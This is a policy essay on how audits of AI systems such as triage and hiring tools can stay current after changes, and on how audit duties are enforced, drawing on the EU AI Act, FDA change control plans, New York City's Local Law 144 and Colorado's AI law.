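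A change in patients can make a tool miss its target with no change to the software. In the corrected results of the triage audit, among patients who needed intensive care, the tool put 92.9 percent of those over 75 and 97.9 percent of younger ones in the two most urgent levels. The overall figure was 96.4 percent because only 29 percent of these patients were over 75. If a large nursing home opened nearby and that share rose to 60 percent, the overall figure would fall to 94.9 percent, below the 95 percent target.

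Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier developer can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. This is an expert judgement, and good public counts of how often deployed systems change are hard to find. There is a little evidence on whether reviewers keep up. METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports each came out about three months after the report. That is fast for an audit, but METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the models now change more in three months than they used to.

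Medical AI changes more slowly, at least officially. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, says that developers generally lock their models once a regulator authorises them.

### Audits on a calendar

The simplest way to keep an audit current is to repeat it at fixed intervals. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 follow a three-year cycle set by ISO/IEC 17021-1. The first audit checks that the company is ready, then that its management system works in practice. The certification body returns for a surveillance audit within 12 months of issuing the certificate and for another the following year. It then carries out a recertification audit before the certificate expires at the end of the third year.

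In a surveillance audit, the auditor doesn't have to examine the whole management system again, but must look at the developer's internal audits, complaints, recent changes and response to earlier findings. The developer must promptly tell the certification body about significant changes to its organisation or management system, and the body can make an extra visit at short notice. A new version of the triage tool would not normally count as such a change, because the certificate covers how the developer works.

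Brundage and colleagues recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Yearly visits are much less useful for software. If a developer releases twelve updates in a year, one of which skipped its tests, an auditor who examines the records of four at random has a two-in-three chance of missing it.

The developer also knows roughly when the auditor will come, so it can postpone a risky release until after the visit or fill in missing paperwork the week before. An auditor can make this harder by asking, without notice, for the records of a randomly chosen week. Repeat visits to factories in Gujarat were unannounced for the same reason.

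### Changes that trigger a new assessment

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment whenever a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change has to do the new assessment.

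Reassessing a system after a change may be cheaper than the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites the EU's general guide on product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. The paper also works through borderline cases, including a retailer's hiring tool that has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

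**Retraining.** The retailer periodically retrains the model on the past twelve months of applications, which slightly changes how well it performs for different groups. Suppose the technical documentation planned for retraining and required women's selection rate to stay at or above 85 percent of men's. A retrained model with a ratio of 90 percent would be within the plan, while one at 80 percent would probably need a new assessment. If the documentation said only that "the model will be retrained regularly", it would be hard to tell whether either model needed one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail such a plan needs.

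Schnurr thinks the change is likely to be substantial if the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. If the retailer only extends the tool from shop jobs to all its vacancies, it is unclear whether the change is substantial. The purpose is still recruitment, but a tool tested on applicants for shop work may rank accountants poorly.

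A change of settings can matter as much as new code. The retailer might lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a menu the vendor provides, and so change which groups get interviews. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that they include lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software does. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.)

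Triggers can also fail when systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one tool to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to watch patients afterwards. The second tool raises the alarm sooner for patients whom the first rated high-risk. The first tool's developer then recalibrates it, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. If this moves some of them from high to low risk, the second tool will wait longer before alerting a nurse about them. Those patients may be less safe even though nobody has substantially modified either system.

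Developers can partly control which changes trigger a new assessment. The more changes a developer describes in its first assessment, the fewer will require a new one. A developer could also divide a large change into small ones. Ten updates that each reduce accuracy by 0.3 percentage points might all look trivial, but together they would lower a tool's accuracy from 97 to 94 percent. An auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the assessment, as well as with the previous version.

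### Changes approved in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new submission. If the developer submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can instead authorise planned changes together with the device.

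Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, a plan has three parts. For the triage tool, they might look like this:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The developer might plan to retrain the model once a year on new hospital records, with the same inputs and the same five levels of urgency.
- The modification protocol sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed in advance. Each version might have to reach 95 percent in every age group, on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.
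- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. A new version might get better at recognising heart attacks and worse at recognising sepsis, so the developer would explain how it would detect and prevent this.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can release new versions without another submission as long as it follows the plan. If a retrained version reached only 94 percent for one age group, the plan would not cover it. According to the 2024 version of the guidance, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could ask a court to have the device seized or its sale stopped. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for new uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or learning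 without supervision.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the developer of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under a plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The developer also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

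Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share in a different sample, 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent). Neither figure shows how often devices without a plan are changed. Some developers may rarely update their products, while others may save up changes for a new submission.

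Outsiders also can't always see what a plan allows. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in public documents, the three parts above and a plan for notifying users, and found all four in only 72 percent of cases. Before buying a device with a plan, a hospital should ask for the pass marks.

A developer could propose easy pass marks, but the FDA reads the plan first and can refuse it. The EU also exempts planned changes, but the developer of a CV tool assesses its own plan under internal control. It could give itself a generous exemption, and no outsider would read the plan unless an authority later asked for the file.

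### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring can catch unplanned changes if the organisation knows how the system normally behaves. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, compared four frameworks that UK government departments commonly use. All four cover checks before launch in detail, but three give little guidance on the handover to live use. Chakraborty proposes treating that handover as a separate step. In an example where software routes letters to officials, the department spends the first weeks of live operation recording which kinds of letter arrive, how accurately the software routes them and how long they take. It then sets the limits that will trigger an alert. The proposal is untested, but the step needs few resources and most organisations could copy it.

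*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, recommends monitoring whether the system is working properly, whether its predictions are accurate and whether patients are better off. A hospital that checked only whether the triage software was running would not learn which patients the software had ranked wrongly. The monitoring plan should say who is responsible and when they must investigate, return to an earlier version or retire the system.

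Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. If the hospital tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, about 64 percent of months will have at least one false alarm. Staff will soon start ignoring the alerts. The hospital would do better to set strict limits on a few important measures, such as missed intensive care patients, and review the others every quarter.

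Incident reports are a poor substitute for this work. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because a decline is not a reportable event. Article 73 of the AI Act has a similar gap. It requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but a tool whose accuracy slips from 96 to 93 percent may never cause an incident that anyone traces to it. The monitoring after sale that Article 72 requires is more likely to reveal the decline.

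The start date of these duties for AI in regulated products isn't entirely clear. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 August 2028 for incident reporting, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026. A device developer should get legal advice before relying on the later date.

Brundage and colleagues want to connect monitoring to the audit conclusion itself. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and what kind of change would require a new review. If a condition stopped holding, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded automatically. The triage report could include conditions like these:

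| Change | How the auditor finds out | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | The software's version number changes | It does not apply to the new version |
| The hospital changes its intake form or paging software | The hospital must give two weeks' notice | It is suspended until someone tests the connection |
| Over-75s exceed half of the patients who need intensive care | Monthly figures from the hospital | The auditor reviews it within a month |
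| Accuracy for any age group falls clearly below the audited figure | Six-month figures from the hospital | It lapses for that age group |

The limit for over-75s gives the hospital some warning. At 50 percent, the tool's overall accuracy would still be about 95.4 percent.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger recertification, and they caution auditors against overreacting to small changes. A certificate would be useless if it lapsed whenever someone corrected an on-screen spelling mistake, so the auditor and the auditee have to agree before the audit ends on which changes will require recertification.

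### Cost, gaps and gaming

The four approaches fail in different ways.

| Approach | Cost | What it can miss | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Predictable | Changes between visits | Postpone a risky release until the auditor has left |
| Triggers | Low until a large change, then possibly high | Gradual decline, and effects on connected systems | Describe a large change as routine, or split it up |
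| Advance approval | High at the start, then low for each update | Changes that nobody predicted | Propose easy pass marks |
| Monitoring | High to set up, with a continuing cost | Harms that nobody measures | Set loose alert limits, or leave bad cases out of the data |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit of one of the most capable models costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four assurance levels. The two highest levels, which need continuous access, might cost several million dollars a year. A company that released six models a year and commissioned a lowest-level audit for each would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Continuous auditing might therefore cost such a company little more than repeated audits, if the two highest levels become feasible.

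Most organisations will need a mixture. For the triage tool, a yearly audit could cover the developer's procedures, a new test could follow each new model, and the hospital could calculate the accuracy figures every month. A hospital that can afford only one of these should probably choose the monthly figures, since it already holds the data and they could reveal a problem from any of the causes. Its contract should also require the developer to announce every new version, so that the hospital knows when there is an update to investigate.

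### When the criteria change

The standard can change even when the system does not. If the hospital raised its target from 95 to 97 percent, the tool's overall result of 96.4 percent would still be correct, but the tool would now fail. The auditor would not need to repeat the test if the hospital had kept the results for each patient. Auditors should therefore keep results in enough detail to apply a new standard.

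Standards bodies usually give certified organisations time to adapt. After ISO revised its information security standard in 2022, companies had three years to move to the new edition. During such a period, two valid certificates can be based on different requirements, and a customer has to check the edition number to see the difference.

Lawmakers can also change who needs an assessment. When the European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in the Digital Omnibus, some AI features in regulated products no longer counted as high-risk. A developer may reasonably cancel an assessment it no longer needs, but its customers should not conclude that the product has become safer.

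### Records and withdrawal

Under Article 18 of the AI Act, a developer must keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and any notified body's decisions for ten years after the system goes on sale or into use. Developers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

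A rejected applicant who complains after eight months might find a complete description of how the CV tool was supposed to work but no record of what it did with their application. An employer should keep its logs at least until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed, within the limits of privacy law. Applicants' data is sensitive, so the employer could store a coded identifier, the score and the model version separately from the CV.

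An auditor may not be able to repeat a decision from logs alone, because that also requires the exact version of the model, its settings and the original input. A hospital can ask the developer to preserve a copy of each version. If the tool relies on another company's language model over the internet, that company may retire the model, and nobody else will be able to run it. In that case, the developer should save the model's full output for a sample of cases while the model is still available.

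Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is meant to get existing copies returned or taken out of use. A hospital could still be ranking patients with a tool that its developer "withdrew" a month earlier, so the hospital should ask which of the two the developer means.

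A system's decisions can still affect people after it is switched off. When the Dutch probation service stopped using OxRec, the people whose risk it had miscalculated since 2018 still had the resulting reports in their files. Anyone who wants to correct these errors needs to know which cases the algorithm handled, which formula it used and who relied on the result. Before switching off a system, an organisation should export these records in a format it can read without the developer's software, and make someone responsible for answering questions about them. This matters most if the developer goes bankrupt, because the Act leaves each member state to decide how the documentation will then remain available to the authorities.

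## Enforcing audit duties

A company that skips a compulsory audit saves the fee and avoids creating a public record of its faults, so a legal duty to be audited changes little by itself. To enforce the duty, a regulator has to:

1. know which companies it covers;
2. detect missing audits and poor ones;
3. make companies fix what is wrong;
4. impose a penalty that, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, costs a company more than it gains by ignoring the law.

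New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of enforcing audit duties. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, and academics and government auditors have checked how well it works. The city has struggled with all four tasks.

### Looking for audits in New York

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students looked for two documents that employers have to publish, an audit report and a notice that tells applicants about the tool. They searched in October and November 2023, about four months after the city began to enforce the law, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then removed documents the students had wrongly counted and asked the employers to point out anything the students had missed.

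The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 (5 percent) had published an audit and 12 (4 percent) a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

An outsider can't tell how many of the 95 percent of employers broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might not use a hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still have been looking for an auditor, or have kept a finished audit secret. It might have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows, or put the documents on a page the students never found. Some of these explanations involve violations and some don't.

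The biggest problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if it dominates the employer's decision, so two employers could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each gave the tool. Applicants never see that weighting. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

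The audits that employers do publish may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the traditional warning level for discrimination. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This evidence comes from auditors' impressions in interviews, but it fits the published figures well. A year later, few reports were public. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of as of early November 2024 and had 44 reports.

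### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

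The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or seek the help available from the city's technology office.

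All 32 companies the department checked came from lists of employers that had published audits, so this exercise could not have caught any employer that had published nothing.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. Few applicants know that a tool has ranked them, and those who do may not get through to the right office. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and nine never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

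Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, had already told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She called its approach "education-first". In its reply to the Comptroller, the department again cited limited resources and added that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because the department had hardly looked for any.

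The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller could not compel it to do so, a weakness the city's audit shared with the audits of hiring tools.

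### Why ignoring the law can pay

The penalty under Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job listing. An employer that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > C

where p is the chance that the city catches and fines it, F is the fine, and C is what compliance costs.

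If an audit costs $20,000 and the employer would face the maximum fine, complying is cheaper when p is above about 3.7 percent. But if the employer expects a bad result, and publishing it would raise the chance of a $5 million discrimination suit by 5 percentage points, the expected cost of complying rises by $250,000 and p has to exceed 49 percent. With two complaints in two years, p was probably far below either threshold. At 1 percent, the expected fine is about $5,500.

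The employers with the worst tools therefore have the strongest reason to hide. A larger fine would help, but the city could also raise p by looking for violations or lower C by limiting how plaintiffs can use a published audit. The same reasoning applies to Illinois, where a first penalty of at most $1 million may be small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

### What changed in 2026

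New York City has a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were among Levine's early priorities. Levine appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

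This addresses the department's complaint about resources, but it is not clear that the city had fined any employer under Local Law 144 by late 2026. Much of the talk of a crackdown comes from law firms and audit companies, which sell services to worried employers.

Hiring more staff also cannot settle who the law covers. Wright and colleagues recommend extending it to any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to publish audits in one format in one public repository. The city could go further and require auditors to notify the department whenever they finish an audit of a tool used for city jobs. Officials could then compare the notifications with the repository to see which employers had paid for an audit but not published it.

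### Colorado rewrites its law before it applies

A duty can also disappear before anyone has to comply, as happened with Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It did not require an outside audit, but the risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments it required would have given auditors something to examine.

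Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They could not agree on changes in 2025, so they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, the US Department of Justice joined the case, and a federal court suspended enforcement. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

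The table draws on comparisons by two law firms, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duties inside the company | Reasonable care, a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments | Record-keeping, but none of the three earlier duties |
| Rights of people affected | Notice, correction and appeal | Notice, an explanation after a bad outcome, correction and human review |
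| Liability | Developer and deployer each liable for the whole loss | Each liable for its share of the fault, and the developer only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The new rights may help someone who has lost a job or been denied a loan. But an applicant who asks for human review learns about only one decision, whereas an impact assessment might have shown that the tool was rejecting a whole group. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects companies to follow governance standards anyway, to show that they took reasonable care. If they do, some voluntary auditing will continue.

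Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new AI law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that until 2030 companies have 60 days to correct a violation before facing action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This cure period gets faults fixed quickly once someone finds them, but it gives companies less reason to look for faults in advance, because a first careless violation will usually bring no penalty.

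The new law may not be enforceable when it takes effect in January. According to the legal news site LawFuel, the suspension covers this law as well. xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask for an injunction, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides. If the state had published final rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file, so nobody could enforce the law when it took effect.

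The state held a hearing on its draft rules on 26 October. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, because a statement of intent does not bind the office later. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules.

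The Chamber's argument is reasonable, since companies can hardly prepare for rules that do not yet exist. The EU gave a similar reason for postponing its high-risk duties. But repeated delays also give companies a reason to wait. An employer that spent money in 2025 on Colorado's impact assessments prepared for a duty that no longer exists, while a competitor that waited avoided the expense.

### Washington against the states

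The Justice Department's part in the Colorado case belongs to a wider conflict between the Trump administration and the states over AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing so. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado had repealed that law two months earlier.

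Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws. In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft would also require audits of frontier developers twice a year, and it met opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

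On that wording, the draft would probably displace the Illinois audit but leave Local Law 144 in force, since New York regulates how employers use a tool, not how developers build it. For frontier developers, the effect depends mainly on whether Congress would replace state audits or only cancel them. Two federal audits a year under clear criteria might well be better than one Illinois audit under criteria the developer writes. A freeze with no federal audit would leave only voluntary promises such as the White House accord.

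Uncertainty weakens enforcement even if Congress does nothing, because a company has good reason to delay hiring an auditor if it thinks the state duty has a 50% chance of disappearing.

### Divided powers and distant developers

Several bodies share responsibility for overseeing hiring tools in New York, and none has everything it needs. The city's consumer department can fine an employer for a missing audit but not for a discriminatory result. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can pursue discrimination, but it normally learns about a tool only after a complaint. The federal government is also now retreating from cases based on statistical disparities. The city has a human rights commission too, and most of the city's technical expertise is in its technology office.

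This arrangement can work if the bodies share what they learn. The Comptroller recommended that the consumer department use leads from other agencies, such as federal discrimination cases that name a hiring tool. The department should also send audit results, such as an impact ratio of 0.5, to an agency that can investigate the employer. Colorado avoids the need for this coordination by giving one office all the enforcement power, but then nobody else can act if that office is busy or unwilling.

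Audit duties are harder to enforce against developers outside the jurisdiction. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and New York City has no authority over a vendor based elsewhere. The city therefore makes the employer responsible for the audit, though the employer may be unable to give the auditor the vendor's training data or code. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. The city's applicants may be better off, or they may face human recruiters whose bias nobody measures.

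The EU has more leverage because its market is larger. The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that sell high-risk systems in the EU, and those based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. Authorities then have someone to ask for the documents, and can order the product off the market if the developer refuses. A single city could gain some of this leverage by forbidding employers to use a tool unless the vendor's contract gives auditors the access they need.

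### Audits for show

A company that cannot avoid an audit may buy one that reveals as little as possible. New York's rules make this fairly easy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an employer can leave some historical data out of the audit, such as data from particular periods, as long as it discloses the choice. The employer could therefore omit the three months in which its tool performed worst.

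Wright and colleagues found an audit with no impact ratios for race, and an employer that published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its tool. The 18 employers with audits had only 13 different reports, because some had published the same report as their vendor. The reports also left out about 20 percent of the possible ratios on the ground that the groups were too small, which mostly affected indigenous applicants.

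An official who only checks that a report exists will accept bad reports along with good ones, which is roughly what happened when the department found one problem among 32 companies. A better check would be to pick a few reports at random each year, obtain the underlying data and repeat the calculation. Regulators also need power over auditors, such as the ability to remove them from a register, because an auditor who sells one empty report has probably sold others.

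### Findings that nobody has to fix

Even an honest audit under Local Law 144 can end with a published number and no further action. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, though they admit any figure would be arbitrary. A minimum would also penalize some employers for bad luck, since ratios for small groups vary widely by chance.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more flexible. A platform whose audit is not fully positive has one month to write a report on how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and must publish the report within three months of receiving the audit. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. New York could adopt the same rule for hiring tools. An employer with a low ratio would have to find the cause, then repair the tool, stop using it or justify it, and the department could fine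 an employer that did none of these. Illinois's Human Rights Act has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so employers must avoid the harm whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

### Does publicity make companies fix things?

Local Law 144 relies on publicity to create pressure that its penalties do not. The best early evidence that publicity can work comes from face analysis. In 2017 researchers tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians. The products were much less accurate for women with darker skin. The researchers published the results in February 2018 and named the companies.

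For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
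| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within about seven months of the first audit. This is encouraging, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, we cannot compare how much each company improved. The named companies might have been planning an update anyway. Amazon disputed the test. It stopped selling face recognition to US police in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audit was at most one of the reasons.

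Later work suggests that naming companies has a real but narrow effect. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested whether products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft could find a face in a slightly degraded photograph, and found that they made more mistakes with older people and people with darker skin. A company can fix the fault that made the news and leave similar faults in related features. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed many AI audits in *AI auditing* and concluded that only some led to accountability.

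Publicity worked for face analysis products partly because they were well known and anyone could buy access and repeat the test. A job applicant cannot test an employer's private ranking tool this way. The Cornell students, who had training and half an hour per employer, usually failed to find even the documents.

### Other ways to apply pressure

**Procurement** contracts can enforce audit duties without a regulator. A hospital could withhold 20 percent of the fee for its triage tool until the developer fixes the fault that affects older patients, and keep the right to cancel if the repair fails. A city that buys software can impose the same terms on a vendor it has no power to regulate. But a buyer protects only itself, and a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

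**Insurance** can make an audit pay for itself. If an employer's cover against discrimination claims costs $200,000 a year and the insurer offers 15 percent off for an audited tool, the employer saves $30,000, more than the $20,000 audit in the earlier example. But the insurer has little reason to care about applicants who never learn why they were rejected, because those applicants don't sue. An insurer that cannot judge the risk may also exclude AI from the policy.

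**Liability** can cover harms that an audit law leaves out. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit would not have caught this, because it does not cover age. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a hiring software vendor could also face discrimination claims, as an agent of the employers using its software. But lawsuits take years, and someone has to suspect the tool before they can sue.

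Whistleblowers are the most likely source of information about a hidden audit, since the people who know about it are the audited company's staff and the auditor. Legal protection should cover both groups. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement should still be able to tell a regulator that a client is withholding a compulsory report.

**Outside testers** need protection too, because many companies' terms of use forbid the fake accounts and automated queries that a good test requires. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who broke such terms to look for discrimination would not commit a crime under the main US hacking law. A company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to punish good-faith research that follows rules on disclosure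 and privacy. A law would protect researchers better, since a company can withdraw its promise when it dislikes the results.

Procurement is probably the quickest of these to use for ordinary business software, because the buyer can start with the next contract. Liability matters most where the person harmed is not the customer, as in hiring. Both work much better when whistleblowers and testers can supply the facts.

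### Should a passed audit protect a company in court?

Some companies would accept audits more readily if a good result protected them from lawsuits. Wright and colleagues partly blame the lack of such a "safe harbour" for the secrecy in New York, where publishing a bad ratio gives plaintiffs evidence and a good one may not protect the company. A company that has paid for a rigorous audit and followed its advice has also behaved better than one that did neither, and a court should be able to consider that.

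Full immunity would be a mistake under present conditions. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors and often write the criteria, so they could buy immunity. An injured person would also lose their claim because of a report they had no part in. And an audit covers only certain questions, so a hiring tool with excellent impact ratios for sex and race might still reject every applicant over 55.

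US medical device law offers a precedent for deciding how much legal protection an audit should give. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims over the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused the same protection to a device cleared through the lighter 510(k) route. The protection depends on how thoroughly a public body has reviewed the product. By that standard, an AI audit that a company now buys from a private firm should give it no more protection than under California's SB 813, where an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

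A narrower protection could deal with the secrecy. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using an audit as proof of discrimination if the employer published it on time and corrected the problem within, say, 60 days. Applicants could still sue and prove their case with the employer's hiring records. An employer that hid the audit or failed to correct the problem would lose the protection, and the court could award higher damages because the employer knew about the problem.
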